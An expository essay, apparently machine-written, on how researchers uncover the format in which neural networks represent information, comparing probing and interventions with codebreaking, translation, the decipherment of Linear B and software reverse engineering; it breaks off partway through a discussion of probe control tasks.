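# How trained neural networks represent information: finding an unknown format

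## What it means to ask how a network represents something

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by doing arithmetic on lists of numbers in a series of stages, called layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's list, multiplies the entries by a large table of numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function (commonly, setting negative results to zero), and passes the new list on. Engineers choose the number of layers and the length of the lists, but a training procedure sets the weights through a very large number of small adjustments, each of which brings the network's outputs a little closer to the correct outputs given in its training examples.

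An activation vector is the list of numbers that a network holds at one layer while it processes an input. A large language model, which is a network that produces text, first cuts its input into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), and every layer then produces one vector per token. The input "Dogs jump." typically produces three vectors at each layer, one for each word and one for the full stop, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. In the seven language models they studied, a single vector held between 1,600 and 5,376 numbers. Whatever the model has computed about dogs and jumping must be in those numbers, because the later layers receive nothing else. But no engineer decided which numbers should carry what information, and reading the numbers does not reveal what they represent. For example, the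 sentence encoding that McCoy and colleagues print as an illustration begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, use two basic tools to study these vectors. The first is the probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to predict some piece of content from activation vectors. To find out whether a layer carries the month, for example, a researcher runs a thousand sentences whose month she knows through the network and collects the layer's vectors. She fits the probe to these vectors, then checks its predictions on sentences she held back. Most probes are linear, meaning that they compare a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold. The second tool is the intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation vector while the network is running and checks whether the output changes as she predicted.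 She might erase part of the vector (ablation), replace the vector with one from a different input (patching), or push it in a chosen direction (steering).

### Content, vehicle and format

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" loosely, for any internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that philosophers of mind usually require the internal state to play the right kind of role in the system, not merely to track some feature of the world. Under either usage, we need to distinguish three things, which Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023) set out in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*.

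The content of a representation is what it is about. A map is about the layout of a region, and a sentence might be about today's weather. The vehicle is whatever carries the content. Coloured paper, binary code on a drive and a pattern of activity in a brain can all represent Ursula von der Leyen's face. Identifying a vehicle means saying which physical differences the system is sensitive to. In a paper map, the printed shapes and colours carry the content, and the type of paper doesn't matter. In a computer, it matters only whether a voltage falls in the range that stands for 0 or the range that stands for 1. In a neural network, the vehicle might be a single neuron (one entry of the activation vector), a direction that runs across many entries, or several units taken jointly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a network in which two internal variables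 together represent whether two facial expressions are the same.

Format is the scheme by which the vehicle carries the content. Numerals show why it needs its own name. In *Vision* (1982), a founding text of the computational study of sight, David Marr noted that the same number, thirty-seven, can be written as 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make it easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten but hard to tell whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Multiplication is manageable in either but much harder in Roman numerals. Marr concluded that any scheme makes some information explicit at the expense of other information, which is pushed into the background and "may be quite hard to recover".

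Accounts differ on what makes two formats different. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani sort them by whether they appeal to the kind of content (a format is analogue if it represents magnitudes), the properties of the vehicle (a mercury column varies continuously, while a digital code comes in discrete types), or the mapping from vehicles to contents. They propose a version of the vehicle account, in which a format consists of the constraints on what computations can do to the vehicles. For someone studying a neural network, the choice of account matters less than it might seem, because she can measure both the mapping and the operations and will want to know both.

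The field's vocabulary makes this distinction harder to maintain. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction to the topic, collects examples of the word "feature" being used in two senses. In one influential interpretability paper, by Olah and colleagues, features are sometimes parts of the network, connected to each other by weights, and sometimes parts of the picture, as when neurons recognise "dog related features". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) traces the confusion to a failure to separate vehicle from content. Using "feature" only for a unit of content, such as the colour red or the month of November, and "neuron" or "direction" for the vehicle that carries it, avoids the problem.

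### The month in three formats

Suppose a network has to keep track of the month. Three of the ways it could do so are these.

With an on/off code, the network uses twelve numbers, one for each month. For November, the eleventh is 1 and the others are 0. On a number line, it uses one number, from 1 for January to 12 for December, so November is 11. On a circle, it uses two numbers, the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius 1. January is at 30 degrees and each later month is 30 degrees further around, so December is at 360 degrees, the same place as 0. November is at 330 degrees, so its coordinates are (cos 330°, sin 330°), or about (0.87, −0.50).

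All three formats contain the same information. Anyone who knows the scheme can recover the month exactly from any of them, and a twelve-row lookup table converts each into the others. The formats differ in the work a later layer has to do to use the month.

Suppose a network has to work out what month it will be three months from now. On the circle, the answer is a rotation by 90 degrees, which turns a point (x, y) into (−y, x). November, at (0.87, −0.50), moves to (0.50, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees, which is February. The same rotation works for every month and uses only weighted sums, which a layer's weights compute directly. On the number line, 11 + 3 is 14, so the network has to subtract 12 whenever the result is over 12. That condition can't be expressed as a weighted sum, so it takes a nonlinear step. In the on/off code, the active entry has to move three places along, with the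 last three places leading back to the first three. Weights can do that too, but it takes twelve separate connections, and nothing in the code makes the step from November to February resemble the step from March to June.

On the circle, a single straight cut can separate December, January and February from the rest of the year, because those months are neighbours. The weighted sum 0.87x + 0.50y measures how close a point lies to January. It is 1 for January, 0.87 for December and February, 0.50 for November and March, and less for all the others, so a threshold of 0.7 separates the three months. On the number line, January and February sit at 1 and 2 but December sits at the opposite end, at 12, so no single threshold can group them. The best threshold falls between 2 and 3 and classifies eleven of the twelve months correctly, but it always gets December wrong.

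But the circle is a worse format for some distinctions. A straight line can only divide a circle into two unbroken arcs, so no linear probe can pick out the months with 31 days, which don't form a single arc. In the on/off code, a linear probe can pick them out by adding the entries for those months.

| | On/off code | Number line | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| November | 1 in the eleventh place, 0 elsewhere | 11 | (0.87, −0.50) |
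| Three months later | move three places, the end leading back to the start | add 3, subtract 12 if over 12 | rotate by 90° |
| One straight cut for December to February | yes | no | yes |
| One straight cut for the 31-day months | yes | no | no |
| Halfway between December and February | two entries at one half | 7, which is July | a point in January's direction |

The formats also differ in the mistakes they invite. On the circle December is as close to January as June is to July, so a little noise in the numbers will sometimes turn one into the other. On the number line December and January are as far apart as two months can be, and the same noise would turn December into November. In the on/off code every pair of months is equally far apart. A pattern of errors is therefore a clue to the format, even for someone who cannot look inside the system. Marr reports an inference of this kind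 about human vision. When people judged how a surface was oriented, the size of their errors stayed uniform over a wide range of orientations, and the researcher, Stevens, concluded that the visual system stores the angles themselves and not their sines, cosines or tangents. (A cosine hardly changes near 0 degrees and changes quickly near 90, so constant noise in a stored cosine would produce large errors at one end of the range and small ones at the other.)

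A real network is unlikely to store the month in two separate entries. The circle might be stretched and off centre, lie in a plane tilted through thousands of dimensions, and have other content added on top. McCoy and colleagues use pairs of letters to illustrate how numbers that people can't read may still have an orderly format. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, then the pair CA is [3, 1], which is easy to read. Stretching, rotating and shifting the space makes the numbers unreadable to a person, but the points keep their arrangement and a network can easily undo the change.

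A vector usually has to represent more than one thing, so a format must also specify how the pieces combine. The simplest proposal, which underlies most current methods, is linear representation. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of these directions. In a small example from McCoy and colleagues, "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], so "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Many researchers suspect that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. But plain addition gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same vector, so a format for sentences also needs a way to tie each element, called a filler (such as the word "cats"), to its position, called a role (such as the subject).

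### What, where, in what format, and to what effect

"How does the network represent the month?" combines several questions. Does the network represent the month at all, or something else correlated with it? At which layers and tokens is the representation found? What format does it have? Does the network use it?

The review *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical hypothesis the form "[relevant information] is represented in [layer or area] in [format]". For example, in a network trained only to sort images into categories, a linear decoder can recover an object's pose from the intermediate layers, though not from the input or the output. This finding identifies a content, a place and, roughly, a format. It doesn't establish that the network uses pose, which a network that only has to name the object could ignore. A state can carry highly relevant information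 in an easily readable form and still have no effect on anything downstream. Testing for such an effect requires intervening on the state, because the decoder is added by the researcher and isn't part of the network.

A failed probe is just as easy to misread. As Baker and colleagues point out, a probe tests a guess about the content and a guess about the format at the same time, so a failure may mean only that the format was different. For example, a linear probe for 31-day months would score poorly on the circle, even though the circle fully encodes the month. Similarly, the signals that leave the retina contain the information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear decoder could identify the object. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear decoder could identify it from the retinal signals themselves, so one could say that the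 retina already represents the object. Whether a format counts as usable therefore depends on what the system reading it can do.

Determining what a state represents poses a separate problem that more data of the same kind will not solve. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called it the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren apply it to neural networks. Suppose an internal state occurs whenever a dog is in view, and occasionally when a horse is in view in bad light. The state could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light, with no mistakes, and the correlations would be the same either way. Similarly, in most writing about the northern hemisphere, a vector that varies with the month also varies with temperature and day length. The usual reply is to look at function, meaning what the rest of the system does with the state. If the network uses the vector to work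 out a delivery date, "month" is a better description than "warmth".

Stricter definitions of representation for language models also involve function. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) restates Harding's criteria, which require that the system use the information in its activations to perform the task and that the activations could in principle misrepresent it. Yetman agrees with much of this but drops the requirement of possible error, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The requirement of use is less disputed and has already changed how experiments are done. As Williams and colleagues recount, early studies found that probes could read from a model's activations whether a statement was true, and one study took this to be the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the state would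 also have to drive behaviour. Marks and Tegmark then revisited the question with new datasets and interventions.

McCoy and colleagues write that understanding a network's representations has at least two goals, determining which features are in them and determining how the network represents those features, which is the question of format. They pursue only the second goal, and design their experiments so that there is little doubt about which features are present. A network that can reverse any list of letters must hold which letters were in the list and where each one stood, so only the format of that information is unknown.

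The format of a representation can remain unknown after a researcher has found its vehicle and content. Suppose she has established that the month is represented in one plane at the tenth layer. The twelve points might form a circle in that plane, a line, or a scatter with no order. For Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani, the whole reason for having a notion of format is that some questions stay open after the vehicles and their contents are known. The format may also differ from one layer to the next. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues against looking for a single format in a network, because a network may well contain several, with different kinds of vehicle.

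### When the format is known and the content is not

The opposite situation also occurs, which shows that the two are independent. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth takes a textbook causal model of the kind associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The season affects how much it rains and how often the sprinkler runs. Rain and the sprinkler each make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. People designed the format of such models, so none of it is hidden. Each node is one variable, the arrows show which variables depend directly on which, and the attached probabilities show how strongly.

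Wentworth points out that readers rely heavily on the labels to understand the model, but the model's calculations don't use them. The same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how both of those affect someone's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's productivity. If we replaced "sprinkler" and "rain" with random strings, the model would make the same calculations, but a reader would no longer know what it was about. To find out, she would have to establish what each node corresponds to in the world, just as someone studying an unlabelled neuron must. Even a node labelled "tree" needs checking, because the label is no evidence that the node reliably tracks trees.

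The structure of a diagram helps narrow down what its nodes stand for. In the sprinkler diagram, the node with two causes cannot be the season, which has none. But it could still be the wet sidewalk or the night's sleep, and the diagram alone doesn't show which. One reader accepted this argument but thought the title claimed too much. The reader wrote that if a probabilistic model does with five unlabelled parameters what a neural network does with five thousand, it is fair to call the probabilistic model more interpretable, but with a trillion against a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. That seems right, and the main argument still holds. A small model with a known format is easier to work on, but someone still has to find out what its parts stand for.

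### Why the format matters

Researchers want to know the format partly because it lets them predict what a network will do with untested inputs. A researcher with a successful probe for the month learns about sentences similar to those she tried. If she also knows that the months lie on a circle and that the network adds months by rotating, she can work out from a handful of cases what it should do for all twelve starting months, and which errors to expect. In one such case with sentences, McCoy and colleagues fitted a proposed format to examples in which the word "scientist" was never the subject, and the format also worked for sentences in which "scientist" was the subject.

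Animal research has used the same reasoning. Female baboons keep track of a social hierarchy that ranks both families and the members within each family. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp, whose proposal Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani discuss, suggests that they represent it in something like a tree diagram. Moving one animal in a tree changes all her relations to the others at once. If baboons instead stored the hierarchy as a list of sentence-like statements ("X ranks above Y", "X ranks above Z"), every quarrel that changed the order would require many separate updates. The two formats could therefore represent the same ranks but lead one to expect different behaviour when the ranks change.

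The other reason is that a targeted edit depends on the format. Suppose an engineer tries to make a network treat December as January by moving December's vector halfway towards February's. On the circle this roughly works, because the new point lies in the direction of January, slightly inside the circle, but on the number line it produces July. In a language example, McCoy and colleagues changed a model's encoding of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Both sentences contain "clever", so besides knowing that the vector encodes the word, they needed to know how it ties a word to its place.

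## Codebreaking, translation and the recovery of an unknown format

Researchers often compare the study of activation vectors to breaking a code, translating a foreign language or reverse engineering software. In each, a person turns symbols she can't read into something she can. The three tasks differ in what she knows at the start, which determines how much of each method researchers can use to find an unknown format.

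### Ciphers with a known system

In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, using the same replacements throughout. The list of replacements is the key. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon worked out the mathematics of such ciphers. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key, and assumed that the enemy knows the family and lacks only the key. So his codebreaker already knows the format, apart from the key, and is trying to recover the content.

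Working codebreakers can't always count on knowing the system used to encrypt a message. William Friedman, a leading American cryptanalyst, treated finding the system as a separate task in the training manuals he wrote between 1938 and 1941. The manuals list four operations: determine the language, determine the general system, reconstruct the key, and establish the message. DuPont's *The Cryptological Origins of Machine Translation* places these manuals in a history that goes back to ninth-century Arabic scholarship.

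Shannon expected the objection and answered that the type of cipher can count as part of the key. Suppose a codebreaker thinks a message might be a substitution, a transposition (which shuffles the order of the letters) or a Vigenère cipher (which cycles through several shifted alphabets). She gives each type a probability and solves for type and key together. A choice among three equally likely types adds only about 1.6 bits to the key. Someone studying how a network represents the month could do the same with the on/off code, the number line and the circle. But this method only works for types on the list. Shannon conceded that nobody can give a probability to an entirely new system without first discovering it, and that for messages between "Martian invaders" the probabilities would be too uncertain to mean anything.

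When the family of ciphers is known, we can calculate how much ciphertext a codebreaker needs. A substitution cipher has 26! possible keys (26 × 25 × 24 and so on down to 1), or about 4 × 10²⁶. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 88.4, so finding the key takes about 88 bits of information. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of remaining keys.

The information comes from the predictability of English. A letter picked freely from 26 would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. A letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because the letters before it make most continuations unlikely. The difference, 3.2 bits a letter, is the redundancy of the language, and it is what counts against wrong keys, since a wrong key has to produce something that looks like English by luck. The number of letters needed is therefore

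88.4 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 28.

Shannon called this the unicity distance. With N letters of ciphertext, the expected number of wrong keys that give readable English is roughly 2 to the power of (88.4 − 3.2N). At 20 letters that is about 22 million, although many of those keys give the same text because they differ only in letters the message doesn't contain. At 28 letters it is less than one, and at 40 about a trillionth.

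A Caesar cipher, which shifts the whole alphabet by a fixed number of places, has only 26 keys, so Shannon could tabulate how each additional letter narrowed the possible readings. After three letters of his example, four readings were still plausible: PER, LAN, TIV and CRE. After four letters, the incorrect reading PERN was more likely than CREA, by 63 per cent to 37. The fifth letter left only the correct reading, CREAS.

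The figure of 28 is a rough estimate. Shannon put the redundancy lower, at 0.7 decimal digits (about 2.3 bits) a letter, but his summary still arrives at about 30 letters because it gives the base-10 logarithm of 26! as about 20. The correct value is about 27, as *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (Diffie, 2015) points out about the 1945 report from which Shannon's paper grew. With that correction, the simple division gives 38 letters. A more careful estimate in Shannon's paper, which allows for letters missing from short messages, gives 27 letters, and experiments put the true figure between 20 and 30.

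The calculation needs a known family of ciphers, which fixes the 88 bits, and known statistics of the plaintext, which fix the 3.2. If the second number were zero, no amount of ciphertext would give a unique solution. Shannon's example is a simple substitution cipher on an artificial language in which every letter is equally likely and independent of the others, so every decipherment is equally plausible. Someone looking for a network's format has neither number, because they don't have a complete list of candidate formats, and they know the statistics of the text that went in but not of whatever the network has extracted from it.

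### Reading a solution into the material

Shannon also used the unicity distance to judge claimed solutions. People had claimed to find hidden messages in Shakespeare's plays and in a manuscript once attributed to Roger Bacon, but their methods were so elaborate, or they used so little text, that critics suspected them of putting the messages there themselves. Shannon trusted a solution if the same system and key worked on much more text than the unicity distance, and was very suspicious of it otherwise.

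The same thing can happen with activation vectors. Suppose a researcher averages a model's vectors for each month, gets twelve lists of 4,000 numbers, and looks for two weighted sums that place the months on a circle. For each sum she can choose 4,000 weights and has only twelve values to match, so she will always succeed unless the twelve lists happen to be related in some special way. She could also place the months on a circle in alphabetical order. Testing new sentences about the same months won't necessarily expose the mistake, because if the network used an on/off code, each new November would land where she had put the old ones. A better test is to choose the sums using eight of the months and see whether the other four fall into their places. They should if the circle is in the network, but there is no reason to expect it if she created the circle by choosing the weights.

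People solve substitution ciphers in newspapers, even though trying the keys one at a time, at a million a second, would take trillions of years. They can do it because they can test part of a key without having the rest. As Shannon explains, a solver can check a guess about one letter against how often that letter occurs and which letters occur beside it. In a message of 200 letters, counting the letters and sorting them into common and rare groups cuts the number of possible keys from about 4 × 10²⁶ to about 2 × 10¹⁴. If a network's format also has parts that can be tested separately, a researcher can test a claim about how the network represents the month without knowing how it represents colour. If everything is mixed together, she has to guess the whole format at once.

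### Russian as coded English

In 1949 Warren Weaver, a director at the Rockefeller Foundation, circulated a memorandum, *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), suggesting that the new electronic computers might translate languages. *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (Hutchins, 1999) calls it probably the most influential publication of the early days of machine translation. In it, Weaver quotes a letter he had sent to the mathematician Norbert Wiener two years earlier. He wrote that when he looked at an article in Russian, he would tell himself that it was "really written in English" but had been coded "in some strange symbols".

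Weaver's main evidence was a story from the war. A mathematician who had learned Turkish in Istanbul wrote a message of about 100 words in Turkish, replaced the accented letters with plain ones, and enciphered it as a column of five-digit numbers. A colleague tried a new deciphering technique on it, and returned the next day with a string of letters, saying that the technique apparently hadn't worked. Apart from missing word breaks and some small errors, the letters were the original message. The colleague knew no Turkish and hadn't known the message was in Turkish. Weaver concluded that languages must share statistical properties that a codebreaker can use without knowing which language the message is in, and that translation might use them too.

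But the story also shows a limit of codebreaking. The colleague had the complete text but thought he had failed, and it took someone who knew Turkish to see that he had succeeded. According to DuPont, Friedman had warned that a cryptanalyst who doesn't know the language may only recognise pronounceable combinations of letters, and needs a translator to finish the job. Weaver himself mentions a contrary case from the First World War, in which American codebreakers took weeks or months to work out that a captured message was in Japanese, and then solved it fairly quickly.

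Treating Russian as coded English confuses translation with codebreaking. The key to an enciphered English message recovers the original exactly, but a Russian article never had an English original, and several different translations may be equally good. Wiener's reply made a related point, that the boundaries of words in different languages are too vague for a mechanical scheme. By the end of the memorandum, Weaver had himself moved some way from the cipher idea. He thought perfect translation was almost surely unattainable, and preferred to translate by way of something that all languages have in common. He compared languages to closed towers whose occupants can barely hear each other shout but share one large basement. He expected languages to have this common basis because they all come from people with much the same vocal organs, brains and needs. A translator therefore has two working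 languages and can check them against a world that their speakers largely share.

Codebreaking and translation can still share techniques. Physics Today's *Applying language translation to code breaking* (2011) reports that Kevin Knight, Beáta Megyesi and Christiane Schaefer used statistical methods from machine translation to break the Copiale Cipher, an eighteenth-century manuscript of some 75,000 symbols and Roman letters. The manuscript's opening pages describe a ritual of a secret society with an interest in eye surgery.

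Translation can succeed without recovering the format. A bilingual speaker may translate very well without being able to state the grammar of either language. Similarly, a verbal decoder, a language model trained to describe another model's activation vectors in words, could produce good descriptions without revealing how the vectors carry what it describes.

### Quine's rival manuals

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that even perfect evidence would settle a translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, someone says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so pointing to one of these is pointing to all of them. To tell these meanings apart, she could ask whether this gavagai is the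 same as that one, but she would first need to know which local expression means "is the same as". A rival linguist who translates that expression as "belongs together with" can translate "gavagai" as "rabbit part" and still account for every answer she gets.

Quine concluded that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers say, or would be disposed to say, and still contradict each other. He thought there would then be no fact about which manual is right. Noam Chomsky replied that this problem is ordinary in science, where the data never force a single theory and people reasonably choose the better one. Quine held that translation has a further problem, because the choice would stay open even if all the physical facts were settled.

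Someone studying a network can rule out at least some of the rival manuals, because they can inspect and change its vectors, whereas Quine allowed his linguist only behaviour. If one account of how the network handles dates requires a separate store for the day of the week and no such store exists, that account is wrong even if it predicts every output. But inspecting the network can't settle the choice between two descriptions of the same mechanism, such as "the month" and "the current twelfth of the year". Quine's problem therefore applies mostly to content rather than format, since whether twelve points lie on a circle doesn't depend on the words we choose for them. The uncertainty about format is mathematical, and arises because the same vectors can be described using different sets of directions.

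### Linear B, where the script and the language were both unknown

Linear B is the closest historical parallel to the search for an unknown format. Arthur Evans found clay tablets in this script at Knossos, on Crete, in 1900. Nobody knew what sounds the signs stood for or what language they recorded. Most scholars started by guessing the language, but the American classicist Alice Kober thought that any decipherment had to begin with evidence from the tablets. She recorded how often each sign occurred, in what positions and next to which other signs, filling 40 notebooks and some 180,000 index cards cut from scrap paper.

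The script has roughly 80 common signs, too many for an alphabet and far too few for a separate sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. Kober then showed that the language was inflected, meaning its words changed their endings according to their grammatical role. She could use these two facts to work out how signs were related without knowing how any of them sounded.

Suppose a syllabic script without final consonants writes the Latin word for "master" as do-mi-nu, do-mi-ni or do-mi-no, depending on its role in the sentence. A reader who doesn't know Latin or the sounds of the signs can still see that the word always begins the same way and ends in one of three signs. The last sign probably combines the final consonant of the unchanging part with the vowel of the ending, in which case the three signs share a consonant. The word for "friend" gives a-mi-cu, a-mi-ci and a-mi-co.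 If the two words change in the same circumstances, the signs for nu and cu share a vowel, and so do those for ni and ci. The reader can then arrange the signs in a grid, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel, without knowing any of the sounds. In 1948 Kober published such a grid for ten signs.

Kober died in 1950. Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended the grid, and in 1952 he tried out the guess that certain words found only on the Cretan tablets were names of Cretan towns, such as Knossos (ko-no-so). Because of the grid, each sound he assigned to a sign fixed part of the sound of every other sign in its row and column. Other words then began to read as Greek, which he hadn't expected because he thought the language was probably related to Etruscan. He could soon check his values against a tablet from Pylos that he hadn't used in the decipherment, where they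 gave the reading ti-ri-po-de for a word next to a drawing of tripods.

Kober worked out a large part of the format before anyone knew any of the content, and with her grid, one correct guess about content then led to dozens more. A researcher could work out how a network represents the months in the same way. She might find twelve clusters of vectors and see that the same rotation carries each cluster to the next and the last back to the first, without knowing that the clusters were months. Once she had identified two neighbouring clusters as January and February, she could identify the other ten.

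The older Cretan script, Linear A, shows that one of the two unknowns can be partly solved without the other. It shares many signs with Linear B, so scholars can pronounce much of it approximately, but they don't know the language and can't read it. Kober also had some help that researchers studying networks don't have. She knew that people had invented syllabic scripts elsewhere, had studied many ancient languages, and could be sure that the tablets recorded a human language.

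### Weights as a compiled program

Reverse engineers of software don't have to assume an underlying human language. They try to work out what a program does from its machine instructions alone. The compiler, a program that turns the programmers' readable text into these instructions, discards the names and comments. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares this work with the study of networks. The weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture (the layout of layers that the engineers chose) to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory. A neuron or direction corresponds to a variable, which is a place in memory that holds one thing.

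An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one holds, and Olah argues that anyone who wants to understand a network's weights must do the same with its activations. He also gives a reason to hope that this will sometimes be easy. Processors handle memory in bytes, so programs tend to keep one thing in each byte rather than scatter it. Similarly, many layers apply their nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. But this doesn't help with the many neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

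An argument that has circulated among AI safety researchers extends the comparison with three imaginary tasks, each of which requires somebody to explain a pile of unknown programs. If the programs are in a familiar language such as Python, she can simply read them. If someone made them by randomly altering machine code until it happened to behave usefully, she has to start almost from nothing with each one. If they are in a consistent language that nobody knows, she first has to learn the language, which is very hard, but then she can read them all.

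On this view, a network as a whole resembles the randomly altered code, but some places inside it resemble the unknown language. Suppose a customer sends orders to an artist who can make any sculpture. If there are only a few possible sculptures, they can number them. If there are very many, it is easier to describe each one by its parts, such as the number of figures, their height and the expression on each face. Either way, the code has to stay the same from one order to the next, or the artist will make the wrong thing. The argument is that if a network contains specialised modules that exchange information, they must also use stable data formats. Those formats would be the best target for research, because learning one would make every message in it readable, and because edits to a channel that exists to carry messages should have few side effects.

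Whether this is right depends on whether networks have modules with consistent interfaces. Part of that premise follows from how networks are built. After training the weights are fixed, so a layer applies the same arithmetic to every vector it receives, and in a language model it does so at every token. For a later layer to use the month wherever it appears in a text, the earlier layers have to supply it in a form that suits those fixed weights. In most language models, each layer also adds its result to a running total that all later layers receive, so many layers can use the same result. McCoy and colleagues' format also worked on sentences with "scientist" in a position that the fitting had never included, which suggests some consistency.

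But none of this requires separate modules or a single format for everything. The customer and the artist were different people before they agreed on a code, whereas the layers of a network are trained together, and each can come to depend on its own selection of directions in the running total. The argument itself allows for this. In it, the part of a network that stores knowledge is expected to serve many small decision rules, and each rule might learn to use that knowledge in its own way, with no common input format. Olah doubts that modules are the place to start. He thinks a program written as one enormous function is hard to understand, but a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables is far worse. The work depends on being able to split activations into understandable parts, and modules would make it easier. On present evidence it seems safer to look for a consistent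 format at one layer, for one kind of content, than to assume that a whole network has an internal language.

### What the codebreaker has to work with

Codebreakers classify attacks by the material available, and the main methods for studying networks fall into much the same classes.

A codebreaker who has only ciphertext relies on statistics. Al-Kindi, who wrote in Arabic in the ninth century, explained how to count the letters in ordinary text, rank them by frequency, and match them with the symbols of a message ranked the same way. The counterpart for networks is unsupervised decomposition, in which an algorithm splits a large set of unlabelled activation vectors into recurring parts. Nobody can count a network's features beforehand, so a decomposition method has to assume something about them, typically that only a few are present at once.

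Codebreakers sometimes know or can guess part of the original text. DuPont describes al-Kindi's advice to look for stock phrases, such as "In the name of God", which traditionally opened Islamic works. Probing is similar in that the researcher has a label for each vector. But a correct guess gives the codebreaker the text that the sender enciphered, while a researcher's labels can be correct without matching what the network represents. For example, a researcher who labels a thousand sentences by month is assuming that the network represents the month rather than something related to it, such as the weather.

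Codebreakers are in the strongest position when they can choose the message that gets encrypted. In 1942 American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese signals meant Midway Island. They had the base there announce by unencrypted radio that its water plant had broken down, and soon intercepted a Japanese report that AF was short of water. A researcher studying a neural network can choose its inputs as often as she likes. She can run "The shop opened in March" and "The shop opened in November" through a model, subtract one resulting vector from the other, and repeat the comparison with a hundred different shops. It is hard to vary only the month, though, because the model may also represent a shop that opens in November as selling Christmas presents.

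### Where a network differs from a cipher

The researcher's greatest advantage is access to the whole network. Shannon's enemy intercepts messages but never sees the key, while the researcher has all the weights and can stop the computation at any layer, change a number and let it continue. If she thinks that rotating a vector by 90 degrees moves the month forward by three, she can rotate it and see what the model writes. Someone deciphering a clay tablet can't run that kind of test. The researcher can also produce as many vectors as her computers can handle, so a shortage of data is rarely the problem.

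On the other hand, nobody designed a network's format, so no designer can confirm a guess about it. The format may also take far more space to write down than a cipher's key. People design ciphers with keys small enough to use, and Shannon remarks that the key of a substitution cipher fits on a small slip of paper. Even if every feature has one direction, writing down the format of a layer with 10,000 features and 4,000 dimensions takes 40 million numbers, and there may be no shorter description. But training favours vectors that the next layer can use, whereas good cipher designers try to make the message hard to extract. This assumes that nothing in the making or training of the network has shaped its vectors to conceal what they carry.

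There may also be no plaintext, at least none in human concepts. Every cryptogram in Shannon's theory comes from a message that somebody wrote, but a network might track a combination of circumstances that helps it predict the next word and that no language has a term for. For this reason, Olah is dissatisfied with defining a feature as a property that people can put into words, since that rules out any feature people don't understand. Without a plaintext, the researcher also lacks the codebreaker's usual sign of success, which is that the letters turn into sentences. She has to judge an unfamiliar format by whether it predicts vectors that she didn't use to find it, and whether the network responds as it should when she changes them.

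## Recovering or translating content without learning the format

Researchers can often recover the information in an activation vector, sometimes word for word, without learning how the vector encodes it. The methods for doing this are among the most successful ways of reading networks. What they show about format depends on what the researchers trained, what data they trained it on, and how they checked the result.

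### What a probe can learn by itself

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, places the best years of probing between 2016 and 2019. In those years, researchers found many properties that a probe could predict from a language model's activations, such as a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length. But a probe may learn the task from the thousands of labelled examples it is trained on, using the activation vector only to identify the word. A high score may therefore be weaker evidence than it seemed that the model represents the property.

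Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict the part of speech of each word in a collection of English sentences, choosing among 45 tags. For a second task, the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary. "Dog" might get tag 17, which it would keep in every sentence. No fact about English predicts these tags, so a probe can only do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's scores on the two tasks its selectivity.

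| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict the real tags about equally well. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise meaningless tags almost as well as it predicts real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. On a harder task, finding which word in the sentence each word depends on, a probe of the same kind scored slightly better on the random version (93.0 per cent) than on the real one (92.3 per cent).

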